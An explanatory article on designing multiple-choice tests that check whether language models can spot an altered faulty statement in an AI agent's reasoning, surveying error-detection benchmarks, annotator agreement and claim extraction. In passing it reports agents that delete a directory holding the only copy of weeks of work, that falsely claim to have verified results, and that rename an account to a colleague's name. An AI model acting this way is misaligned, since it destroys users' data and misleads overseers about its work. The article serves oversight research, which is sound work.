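# Multiple-choice tests of whether language models can spot faulty steps in an agent's reasoning: how they are built and what they show

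## What the test asks a model to do

A multiple-choice error-spotting test measures whether a language model can recognize a mistake in reasoning that an AI system wrote. Each question shows the model a few statements from that reasoning, and the model has to pick the one incorrect statement. Test makers usually take sound reasoning and change one statement, so they know the right answer in advance and can grade the answers with a short script.

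The reasoning comes from an *agent*, a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading their results. The ordered record of a whole run is the agent's *trajectory*. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides every step of a trajectory into a thought (what the agent wrote to itself), an action (what it did) and an observation (what came back from the environment). The thoughts, divided into steps, make up the *reasoning chain*. Not every record contains thoughts. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from their errors, defines a trace as including the agent's reasoning only where it is available. A *statement* is one self-contained claim from the reasoning chain that a reader can judge true or false, such as "the hotel charges $140 a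 night". "I should look at hotels next" is not a statement.

### Why people want models that check reasoning

People now give agents long tasks and judge them mostly by whether the end result passes, which can hide mistakes made along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted the largest directory it could find, and finished the job. The directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks, but the outcome check still scored the run as solved. Across the runs they studied in software engineering, computer use and science, agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% and never detected it in 38.5%.

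A careful human reader might catch such mistakes, but agents produce a great many trajectories, which can reach 200 steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that tracing failures by hand is prohibitively expensive and tends to give inconsistent results. Another language model could do the checking instead. During a run, it could raise an alarm before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters more for agents than for mathematics, where a solver can backtrack from a wrong step. Developers could also use a checker after the run, to choose the best of several attempts or to supply a training signal. This work is part of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. Because the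 checker is also a model that can make mistakes, it needs to be tested too.

### An item, with one worked through

One question in such a test is an *item*. Formally, an item consists of a context *C*, a set of *k* statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, and a key *y*. Each statement is either correct or erroneous given *C*. Exactly one is erroneous, and *y* is its number. The model reads the context and the statements and returns a number; the answer is right if that number equals *y*, which blind guessing achieves once in *k* tries. The other *k* − 1 statements are the *distractors*. (The usage is a little confusing for anyone who remembers school exams, where the distractors are false and the key is true. Here it is the other way round.)

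Suppose an agent is planning a two-night trip on a budget of $700. It searches for hotels and finds one at $140 a night. Its reasoning chain runs: the $140 is the price of one night, so lodging costs $280, so $420 remains for everything else. A test maker keeps the last two claims, rewrites the first, and offers the model three options:

- A. Lodging for the trip costs $280.
- B. The $140 covers both nights.
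- C. After lodging, $420 of the budget remains.

The context holds the task and the search result. Two nights at $140 come to $280, so A is correct. Taking $280 from $700 leaves $420, so C is also correct. B contradicts the search result, which gives $140 as the price per night, so B is the faulty step the model should pick. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, and the error lies in how the agent read a tool's output. In a live run, an agent that believed B would think it had $560 left, spend it, and end up $140 over budget.

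The test maker chooses how much context to show, and that choice changes the task. If the item left out the search result, a model could no longer check the claims against evidence, only against each other. It could still find the answer by elimination. If B were true, lodging would cost $140, and A and C would both be false, which would break the rule that there is exactly one error.

Because each item must have exactly one faulty statement, the test maker has to ensure that all the distractors are correct. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that 9.6% of all units of reasoning are faulty claims. If a test maker drew three distractors at random from similar trajectories without checking them, and the faults were independent, about one item in four would contain at least one faulty distractor (1 − 0.904³ ≈ 0.26).

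### Four tasks that are easily confused with this one

Several other tests also have a model look for mistakes in reasoning, and reports of "error detection" scores often leave unclear which task the model did. To see how these tasks differ, suppose the agent planning the hotel trip made the mistake itself, with no test maker involved. Its chain reads: (1) the $140 covers both nights; (2) lodging costs $140; (3) $560 remains. It then books $560 worth of activities.

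*Finding the earliest error in a chain.* The model sees the whole chain in order and returns the number of the first wrong step, here step 1, or a code meaning that every step is correct. It is asked only about the first error because later steps are hard to judge. Step 3, for example, follows from step 2 but is false. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a solution computes *x* = 2 where it should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. A multiple-choice item avoids this difficulty because its distractors come from reasoning that contains no errors. However, it also guarantees that an error is present and leaves the model only *k* places to look.

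A test can ask the model to judge a whole chain right or wrong, and the chain in the hotel example is wrong. It matters whether the verdict is about the final answer or the reasoning, because a correct answer can follow faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found an erroneous step in 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer in the hardest quarter of their benchmark, which uses problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Agents make such errors too. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent gave the correct title of an essay but claimed to have independently verified seven talks and every constraint in the question, and the trajectory did not support that claim. Under many of the simpler prompting set-ups, the checking models reported no error, apparently because the answer was right.

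Researchers call the task of naming the step that made an agent fail *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as predicting, from a transcript of *n* steps that ends in an incorrect answer, the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Such an error is a *decisive error*, one that makes the task fail and that the agent never repairs. In the overspent trip, the decisive error is step 1. If the agent had noticed at checkout that the price was per night and cut back its plans, step 1 would still be false and could still be the correct answer to a multiple-choice item, but it would not have caused a failure.

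Attribution therefore requires judging both truth and cause and effect, and the answer is not always unique. Some trajectories have several acceptable answers in Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 annotated failures. *DeFA* (2026), which proposes a method for the task, counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the acceptable answers. It also uses a looser score for predictions within one or three steps.

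In a *free critique*, the model reads a solution and says in its own words what is wrong with it. The abstract of *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets of expert-checked solutions, lists critique, along with debate between models, as a way to extend human supervision to difficult problems. Free critique is probably the closest of the four tasks to what a person wants from a reviewer, but it is the hardest to grade because a person or another model has to read each critique and decide whether it identifies the error. For example, a critique of the hotel plan that said "the budget looks tight" would be reasonable but would miss the error.

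| Task | What the model returns | Answer for the hotel trip | Can the answer be "no error"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One of *k* statements | "The $140 covers both nights" | No |
| Earliest error | A step number | Step 1 | Yes |
| Whole chain | Right or wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Failure attribution | A step number, in a run that failed | Step 1 | No |
| Free critique | Prose | "The $140 is for one night, so lodging costs $280" | Yes |

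Another variant has the model label every step. Fan and colleagues use three labels for agents' steps: +1 for a step that is correct and makes progress, −1 for one that is incorrect or harmful, and 0 for reasonable exploration that makes no progress. For example, an agent that tries a valid web address and gets an error page would get a 0, because it has made no mistake but has not advanced. Multiple-choice items have no equivalent of the 0 label, since every statement in them has to be plainly true or plainly false.

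### Where the task comes from

These tests grew out of work on mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, in which people labelled about 800,000 steps in some 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative. It was mainly used to train *process reward models*, which score each step of reasoning rather than only the final answer. It was small as a test, with only 90 complete solutions suitable for identifying errors by Zheng and colleagues' count, because most solutions in its test set stop at the first mistake.

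BIG-Bench Mistake applied the task to symbolic reasoning, with 2,186 reasoning chains from five puzzle-like tasks. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a version of its prompt, in which the model must not solve the problem and must return the number of the incorrect step, or −1 if there is none.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,975 items covering mathematics, medicine, biology, physics, chemistry, logic and coding. For each item, the tested model has to say whether a solution is correct, name the first wrong step if there is one, and explain what is wrong with it. Three models from early 2024 wrote the solutions, 40.3% of which were correct. A script could score the verdict and the step number. GPT-4-Turbo graded the explanations in place of an expert, but only when the tested model had found the right step. The benchmark therefore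 combines three of the tasks in the table and puts the free-form one last, which leaves fewer answers to grade.

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, set the format that most later tests copy. It has 3,400 solutions, which twelve models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. The model under test names the earliest error or says there is none. In one example, the problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and ends up with *n* = 28. The identity is false because the cosine changes sign, and the correct value of *n* is 152. The model should name the step with the false identity, and the steps after it contain no new error.

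Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions, with three assigned to each at the start and up to five if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts could agree. Labelling this way is expensive, which helps explain why a test maker might prefer to insert errors deliberately and so already know where they are. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9, on a scale that balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones. Both models are long out of date, so the gap between them is more interesting than the scores themselves. o1-mini, which was built to reason at length, did far better at checking than GPT-4o, a general model.

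### What has followed

Later benchmarks use the same format for other subjects. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 chains in science and logic, and both process reward models and general language models were markedly weaker at spotting errors in these subjects than in mathematics. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings, with a judgment on every step. These chains can go wrong before any inference starts, for instance when the model reports a noise that is not on the recording. The hotel error is similar, since the agent misreads its evidence and then reasons correctly from it.

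Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 agent trajectories with 8,509 human-labeled steps. The models leaned toward labeling steps as correct and had particular trouble telling harmless exploration from error. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether a checker, given the history up to a single decision, can tell a correct tool call from an incorrect one.

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark from 1,423 long trajectories and asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake. No model found it in more than 26.8% of software engineering runs or 32.3% of computer use runs, and accuracy fell as the trajectories got longer. Language models in general still seem capable of the task, since a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, located errors better than any of the six after the team trained it on the human labels.

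### The exact form is rare

No published benchmark appears to apply this exact multiple-choice form to agent trajectories, where a model sees several statements from a run and picks out the one that was altered. Parts of the design exist separately. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* uses the single claim as its unit of analysis, but it studies coding agents rather than testing checkers. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaces one step of a human-verified PRM800K chain with a plausible but illogical rewrite, but the chains are mathematical and involve no agent.

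The most similar multiple-choice test is probably APTBench (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), which turns agent tasks and successful trajectories into nearly 6,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice. It was built to test *base models*, which cannot run as agents because they have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A typical question shows the first steps of a trajectory and asks for the best next plan. The right option is what the successful agent did, and the wrong ones are often versions of it that a language model has altered to make them worse.

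APTBench planning questions reverse the arrangement in the hotel item, since they have one sound option among several spoiled ones, whereas an error-spotting item has one spoiled option among several sound ones. Two other APTBench question types are closer to error-spotting. In one, the model has to pick the faulty piece of code from a file, with other pieces of the same file as the alternatives. The fault is real, but it is in software, not in an agent's reasoning. In the other, the model sees a research report and a web page that the report cites, and has to choose which of the report's statements the page supports. This tests claims against evidence, but several options can be right, and the wrong ones are statements unrelated to the page, not distorted versions of what it says.

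*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also takes its questions from trajectories. Each of its 502 questions stops a run at a point where two attempts diverged, or where an agent took a direction it later abandoned, and the model chooses the better of two directions without seeing what came next. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%. The task is mostly to predict which direction will turn out better. The 14 models averaged 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible in the record, but 21.0%, slightly below guessing, where the evidence came only from substantial later work. Only the first kind of question resembles checking a statement, and even there the label records which direction worked out better, which is not quite the same as recording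 that a claim was false.

Most of the evidence about how well models would do on multiple-choice error-spotting items therefore has to come from these related tests, but their raw scores can't be compared directly with multiple-choice scores. In the trajectories that Rahman and colleagues collected, computer-use runs averaged 33 steps. A model that picked a step at random from a run of that length would find the first mistake about 3% of the time, and their best score, 32.3%, is about ten times that. On a four-option item, 32.3% would be hard to tell from guessing, which would score 25% on average.

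## What counts as an erroneous step

An agent that mistakes a nightly price for the price of two nights has plainly made an error, because the search result contradicts it. Mistakes are less clear-cut when an agent reasons badly from true claims, leaves something out, or makes a poor choice without asserting anything false. Researchers who label trajectories treat these cases differently, so two benchmarks that both report how often models "find the error" may have counted different things. Writers of multiple-choice items need one statement that is clearly wrong and several that clearly are not, so they have to decide what counts as an error for every option.

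### Kinds of error

A *false claim* is the simplest kind of error, but the test maker still has to choose what to check the claim against. Suppose the hotel raised its price an hour after the agent searched. "The hotel charges $140 a night" is now false, although it matches everything the agent has seen. Rahman and colleagues would not count it as an error, because their annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time. Multiple-choice items need a similar standard, since the model taking the test can judge a step only from the context.

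The context also has to contain evidence that exposes the error, and real trajectories sometimes lack it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In the other 28%, a checker would have needed information from outside the record to spot the error by then.

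An *invalid inference* can start from true claims. Suppose every hotel with a "verified" badge has passed an inspection, and an agent learns that its hotel has passed one. If the agent concludes that the hotel has the badge, its inference is invalid, because hotels without the badge may pass inspections too. This is a logical fallacy in the taxonomy of nine reasoning faults that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Content Safety*. The fault is harder to test when the hotel does have the badge, because the step is faulty but the statement "the hotel has the badge" is true. A test maker can then use the fault only by including the reason in the statement ("the hotel has the badge because it passed an inspection").

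An *omission* is even harder to fit into a test item. If the traveler asked for step-free access and the agent searched by price alone, every sentence in its reasoning may be true. The mistake may lead to a false claim later, such as "this hotel meets all of the traveler's requirements", which a test maker can use as the faulty step. But the agent first went wrong in the search, so an annotator who has to name one step could reasonably pick either the search or the false claim.

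Agents also *state claims too broadly*. An agent that has read one page of results might write that $140 is the lowest price in the city, when the page shows only that $140 is the lowest price listed there. If the broad claim happens to be true, it is an error only if the test requires statements to be supported by the evidence. An item that leaves this requirement unclear may have two defensible answers.

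Finally, an agent can make a *poor decision* that asserts nothing. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming an account is neither true nor false, and the reports of waiting were literally accurate. The agent falsely believed that Alex had received the question, but a test built from statements could catch this mistake only if the agent had written that belief down.

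Decisions like this are common. In the same 95 runs, the faults that led to failure were mostly wrong decisions made despite adequate information, or fabrications, in which the agent asserted something it had not observed. Among the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, about 69% were faults in acting and planning. A test that uses only statements therefore leaves out many of the faults in a run. It may still cover many of the original errors, because 69% of the reasoning faults were new errors, compared with 35% of the faulty actions, which mostly resulted from something earlier.

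Kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort the same mistakes and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.66 for ten broad families of error, but only 0.30 for the specific category.

### Guesses, corrections and idle remarks

A plainly false sentence is not always an error, because the model may have assumed it on purpose. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 reasoning chains into graphs that show how each step relates to earlier ones. The chains came from five models working on competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. One type of step is the assumption, a premise that the model marks as possibly untrue. The graphs contain 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, in which the model assumes something false to refute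 it. Another 2,514 patterns link assumptions together, typically to try out options one at a time.

"Suppose the $140 covers both nights" is not an error, even if the $140 covers only one night, because it is only an assumption. The agent makes an error if it later treats that assumption as fact and budgets accordingly. A test maker who shortens the sentence to "the $140 covers both nights" turns a legitimate assumption into a false claim that the agent never made.

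Errors that the solver corrects raise a different problem. In one of the chains, a model working out the weight of a chemical group wrote that it "would be 16 + 13 = 31?", then corrected itself to 45, the right answer. Such local checks occurred about 19 times per chain. An item whose context includes the correction reveals the answer. The item still works if the context leaves the correction out, because the earlier statement is still false, but it then tests the model on an error that the original solver had already corrected.

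Models' corrections of their own steps are not reliable enough to supply test makers with ready-made errors. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps as valid, compared with 84% of the replacements.

Then there are false remarks on which nothing depends. If the hotel's page gives its opening year as 1978 and the agent writes 1987, the claim is false and easy to check, so it could serve as the key of an item. Someone trying to find out why the trip went over budget would not care about it. Rahman and colleagues' definition leaves it out, since they count a step as an error only if the agent commits to it, it is wrong on the available evidence, and it takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. (Read literally, that last condition would make recovery impossible, but they do allow for a later step to offset the error.)

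The table below applies three standards to these cases. In the last column, a step is a decisive error if it makes the task fail and the agent never repairs it.

| What the agent did | Could it be the key of an item? | Is it an error for Rahman and colleagues? | Is it decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed that $140 covers both nights, then rejected the idea | No | No | No |
| Claimed that $140 covers both nights, then corrected this two steps later | Yes, if the context hides the correction | Yes, if the agent had committed to it | No |
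| Gave the wrong opening year and never used it | Yes | No | No |
| Booked a non-refundable room before checking for flights | No, since it asserts nothing | Yes, if the risk was clear at the time | Yes, if there were no flights and the trip failed |

### Errors that change the outcome

Lee and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate how often errors affect the final answer. For the mathematics and science problems, a judge model marked each reasoning step as valid or invalid, and they then checked whether a path led from each invalid step to the final answer. In the three models built to reason at length, only 14.4% of the invalid steps fed into a wrong final answer.

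Most of the others, 79.6% of all erroneous steps, were *unused*, meaning that no path connected them to the answer. This happened particularly when a model tried an approach and then abandoned it. For example, an agent might miscalculate the cost of one hotel and then choose a different one. The remaining 6.0% were *neglected*, meaning that the model used the faulty step as a premise but still reached a correct answer. For example, an agent might put the cost of two nights at $260 when it is $280, and still correctly conclude that lodging fits within a $700 budget.

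These figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model drew the arrows, and an arrow it missed could make a harmful error look unused. On chains that people had already annotated, the model's arrows scored 0.646 on F1, which combines the share of real connections it found with the share of its connections that were real. It scored 0.869 on a set that the researchers made by correcting the model's own output, which is an easier comparison.

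It is also unclear how far the result carries over to agents, since these were chains of reasoning about questions and involved no actions. An agent may already have deleted a file or sent an email before it abandons an approach, whereas an abandoned approach to a mathematics problem has no further effects. The share of harmless errors is therefore probably lower for agents.

On a multiple-choice item, a model earns the same credit for spotting a harmless error as for spotting one that makes the run fail. A high score would show that the model recognizes false statements, but someone debugging a failed run also needs to know which errors contributed to the failure.

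### How well people agree on the decisive error

Even people find it difficult to pick out the decisive error in a long run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to identify it in 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench*. The runs cover travel planning (685), software repair, terminal tasks, web browsing and service tasks, and all of the errors occurred naturally. The runs average 156 recorded steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error.

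The annotators looked for the earliest step that introduced an error relevant to the failure and not fixed by the end. If one agent followed another's faulty instruction, they attributed the error to the instruction. If an agent assigned to check the work missed a mistake, they still labeled the step that introduced it.

Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labeled the trajectories, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. More than one student annotated 294 of the trajectories, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Only about one in six disagreements was by five steps or fewer. Mostly, the students had different events in mind. They chose the same step in 59.0% of pairs when they blamed the same agent, but in only 3.8% when they blamed different agents.

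An example from the benchmark shows why. An agent was planning a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. It recorded the nightly price of each place to stay as the total for two nights. It chose the one listed at $317, which cost $634 for the two nights. With flights at $596, the trip came to $1,230 before food. During the planning, another agent corrected an unrelated arithmetic error in the food budget but left the lodging figure unchanged.

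The decisive error is labeled at step 73, where the agent recorded the price of a place it never booked. It recorded the $317 place at step 74. The label follows the rule because the misreading first appears at step 73, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the log shows no direct dependence of step 74 on step 73. The search result also didn't indicate whether its prices were per night. That information comes from the planning benchmark's rules, so an annotator who judged the agent only on what it had seen might not have called this an error.

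Two experts resolved the disagreements, and a final review removed 60 of the 1,200 trajectories because their labels were ambiguous or poorly supported. These steps should have improved the labels, but 747 of the 1,041 trajectories in the main round of annotation had only one usable annotation, so there was no second one to compare it with before the final review.

Models did much worse than the students. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the labeled step in 2.8% to 13.2% of runs, and Zhang and colleagues' method found it in 24.1%. Their method summarizes the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. The 294 trajectories with several annotations allow a fairer comparison with people. On these, the method matched a randomly chosen student's label 23.5% of the time on average,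 while students matched each other in 40.3% of pairs. Part of the models' low accuracy therefore reflects how hard the steps are to label, but a gap remains.

Other groups report better agreement. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a κ of 0.73 on the location of the first mistake, in trajectories that were mostly much shorter. Length and subject also seem to matter within a single benchmark. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for conversational tasks and 0.674 for longer runs with more code. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers had an agreement of 0.64 on a similar scale before discussing their answers. They then talked until they agreed on every label, but this doesn't show that three other developers would have settled on the same labels.

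Some of the disagreement may have no correct resolution. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest departure that led to the failure, and in 37 of 88 runs it came before the step that human annotators of Who&When had marked as decisive. The annotators were marking something slightly different, the step whose correction would have saved the run. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the problem by labeling a set of contributing steps, including every repeat when an agent keeps running the same fruitless search.

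### Testing a label by restarting the agent

Annotators work from a finished transcript. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading alone cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the run at an intermediate point, changing one thing in its history, and letting the agent continue.

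Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They leave the history as it is and restart a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run, to see how often it still succeeds. Write *h*ₜ for everything that has happened up to step *t*. The value of that history is the agent's chance of success from there with its remaining steps:

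*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | *h*ₜ, remaining steps)

The loss at step *t* is the difference *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). In a failed run, *V* starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses over the whole run add up to that success rate. If the agent normally solves a task half the time, the losses in a failed run add up to 0.5.

Restarting the agent after each step can test whether the step a judge labeled as the mistake caused the failure. The step is a cause if the chance of success falls there, but a symptom, such as the first failing test, if the chance had already collapsed. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts after step 5. At step 6, having decided that the bug must be in a different part of the program, it ran a harmless file search, and it succeeded in 0 of 32 restarts after that. Three of the four judges chose step 17, where the agent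 first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the other chose step 49, a test run that passed.

Shen and colleagues built such curves for 47 failed runs and compared them with the answers of four OpenAI models, which used Rahman and colleagues' instructions for finding the first mistake. The models named a step in 162 answers. In 107 of those (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall at the named step, and only 7 answers identified the step where it fell most. Sixty-seven answers named a step before that point, so the models were not simply choosing steps too late.

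The judges also disagreed with each other. Over 57 runs, including 10 successful ones, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer in 21, the most for any two models of different lineages. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, agreed in 52, but they are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Each of them reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, and in all 10 when the researchers repeated the study with a weaker agent. Their instructions defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome, so they should have reported none. They may have identified real but harmless mistakes, which don't count as errors under that definition.

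High agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, but some datasets rely on it. For *ReCast* (2026), three models from different companies chose the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs, and a unanimous or majority vote settled 1,112 of them without manual review. The models were unanimous in 766 runs.

The restart test also has limits. Each curve took 331 restarts on average, and in simulations that many restarts identified the exact step where the agent's chances fell most only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined gradually over many steps, so there was no single step to find. Runs are also hard to restore faithfully. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 trajectories exactly, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that snapshots that looked identical could behave differently from the original run because they did not include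 the state of a random number generator.

The restart test measures how much a step harmed a particular agent's results, not whether a statement is true. A false claim may do no harm because the agent would usually catch it at the next step. Restarts can show which errors are decisive, but they can't determine the correct answer to a multiple-choice item.

### Why test makers insert errors

Error injection avoids most of this trouble. A test maker who alters a correct statement knows exactly where the error is, without half an hour of reading or hundreds of restarts. This is the main reason for building tests this way. Injection also makes large benchmarks practical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels, obtained by replaying the start of a run and adding one error.

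A statement can still be true after the test maker changes it, so the test maker has to check the new version against the context. For example, if "the lowest price on the first page" is changed to "the lowest price in the city", that price may happen to be the lowest in the city too.

The unaltered statements also need checking, even if they come from successful runs, because those runs can contain errors that were overlooked and that later steps did not use. A model that picked one of these errors would lose the point even though it had found a real mistake.

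The alteration also doesn't show whether the error would have affected the outcome. To find out, the test maker would have to put the altered statement back into the trajectory and let the agent continue from there. Some agents would use the wrong price in the booking, and others would notice it at checkout.

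## Extracting statements and keeping them varied

Test makers have to extract statements from the trajectory before they can alter them, and agents rarely write in single, checkable claims. The agent planning the hotel trip might have written, "OK, so $140 a night. That's $280 for the stay, which leaves $420, should be plenty. Let me look at museums." This passage contains three usable statements (the price per night, the cost of the stay and the money left over), plus an opinion and a plan. The usable statements still need rewriting, since "that's $280 for the stay" means little without the sentence before it.

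Most methods for extracting statements and keeping them varied come from work on checking facts in text written by language models. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* applied them to agents on a large scale. The researchers ran four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software engineering problems, which produced 400 trajectories with 28,001 steps in total. They used only models with downloadable weights because companies typically hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, which restricts test makers in the same way.

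### From a chain to a list of claims

Extracting statements starts with dividing the chain into pieces. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers cut at every blank line, which is easy and leaves the text unchanged. But a paragraph can contain more than one thought. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted pieces of reasoning by kind of thinking and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained only one kind. In a sample of 100 chains, cutting at every sentence instead raised the share of single-kind pieces from 73.2% to 89.0%, but gave annotators 1.63 times as many pieces to label.

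Test makers can also cut the reasoning at words such as "now" that tend to open a new step. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared this method with a language model's divisions of 545 chains. The two matched for 91.5% of pieces, and nearly all the others were too long. Long pieces do little harm here, because the test maker extracts the claims one by one anyway. Cutting too often is riskier, since it can separate a claim from the words that give it meaning.

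A language model can also split the reasoning into steps, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that the model's divisions vary from one run to the next and that it may change the text. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) keeps the text unchanged by having the model decide only whether a new step begins after each sentence. A program then assembles the steps from the original text. Numbering the segments also helps. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of agents solving interactive CAPTCHAs, split each attempt into numbered segments (a median of 217) so that a judge model could cite the exact passage where a wrong belief first appeared.

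The coding researchers had less splitting to do because their trajectories were already divided into steps. They gave the reasoning from each step to a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to find the checkable claims. A claim qualified if it concerned the task and could be checked against evidence such as the task description, the original code or a library's documentation. Plans, open questions and remarks about moving around the files did not qualify. Claims about the agent's own edits were also excluded, so a test built from this material would not cover claims such as "my patch now handles empty lists", which a reviewer would want to check.

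Passages with checkable claims made up only 18.5% of the agents' reasoning *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write), and about 59% of steps contained no such claim. There were still 76,537 claims in total, an average of 191 per trajectory.

Extractors need explicit instructions about what to leave out. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared several methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, after three people had labeled which sentences contained a factual claim. Two of the methods had no instructions for sentences without a claim, and they correctly skipped only 2.7% and 6.5% of them. Their own method, Claimify, first decides whether a sentence contains anything to verify. It correctly skipped 88.3% of the sentences without a claim and still recognized 93.9% of those with one. The problem is likely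 to be worse with agents, because factual claims make up far less of their reasoning than of the Copilot answers, where 63% of sentences contained one.

Sources differ on whether guesses count as claims. The coding researchers included tentative conclusions, such as one agent's remark that a function was "likely what we need". *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, discards speculation. Discarding guesses is safer for a multiple-choice test because a guess, like an assumption, becomes a firm claim if the extractor drops a word such as "likely".

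### Making each claim stand alone

Next, the extractor rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "That's $280 for the stay" becomes "A two-night stay at the hotel costs $280". A claim can read well and still lack a condition that affects whether it is true. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith expresses support for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of something else and call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether adding the missing context would change what a fact-checker finds. Between 78% and 81% of claims passed this test, depending on the method and the search engine.

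Claimify discards a sentence if it can be read in two ways and the context doesn't show which one the writer meant. A test maker can do the same, because a trajectory yields far more claims than the three or four that an item needs.

How finely to divide the claims is less obvious. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into two claims, but that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". The coding researchers stopped at the smallest proposition a reader could judge independently, with its conditions still attached. This suits multiple-choice items, where a statement that combines two claims could be half right. Dividing further produces statements that imply one another, so altering one might make another false as well.

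A model that rewrites claims may also correct them without being asked. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells the extractor to copy each claim as written, even if it looks wrong or contradicts another. In a multiple-choice item, a corrected claim would be true but would no longer match the reasoning it supposedly came from. More generally, Metropolitansky and Larson found that 89.1% to 99.2% of extracted claims followed from their source, depending on the method.

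The coding researchers required a verbatim quote with each claim to catch any the extractor had made up. A program looked for the quote in the original reasoning and repeated the request once if the quote was missing. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a method for summarizing documents, also stores the claim and its quote separately. It asks the model for the quote rather than its position in the text, because models miscount positions.

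A matching quote shows where a claim came from, but not that the extractor interpreted the quote correctly. "That's $280 for the stay" appears word for word in the hotel agent's reasoning, so it would pass the check even if the extractor had paired it with the claim that the hotel charges $280 a night.

The extractor in the coding study also assigned each claim to one of four types. It received the task description and the recent tool results, but not the correct solution or the test results, so it could not label claims with hindsight.

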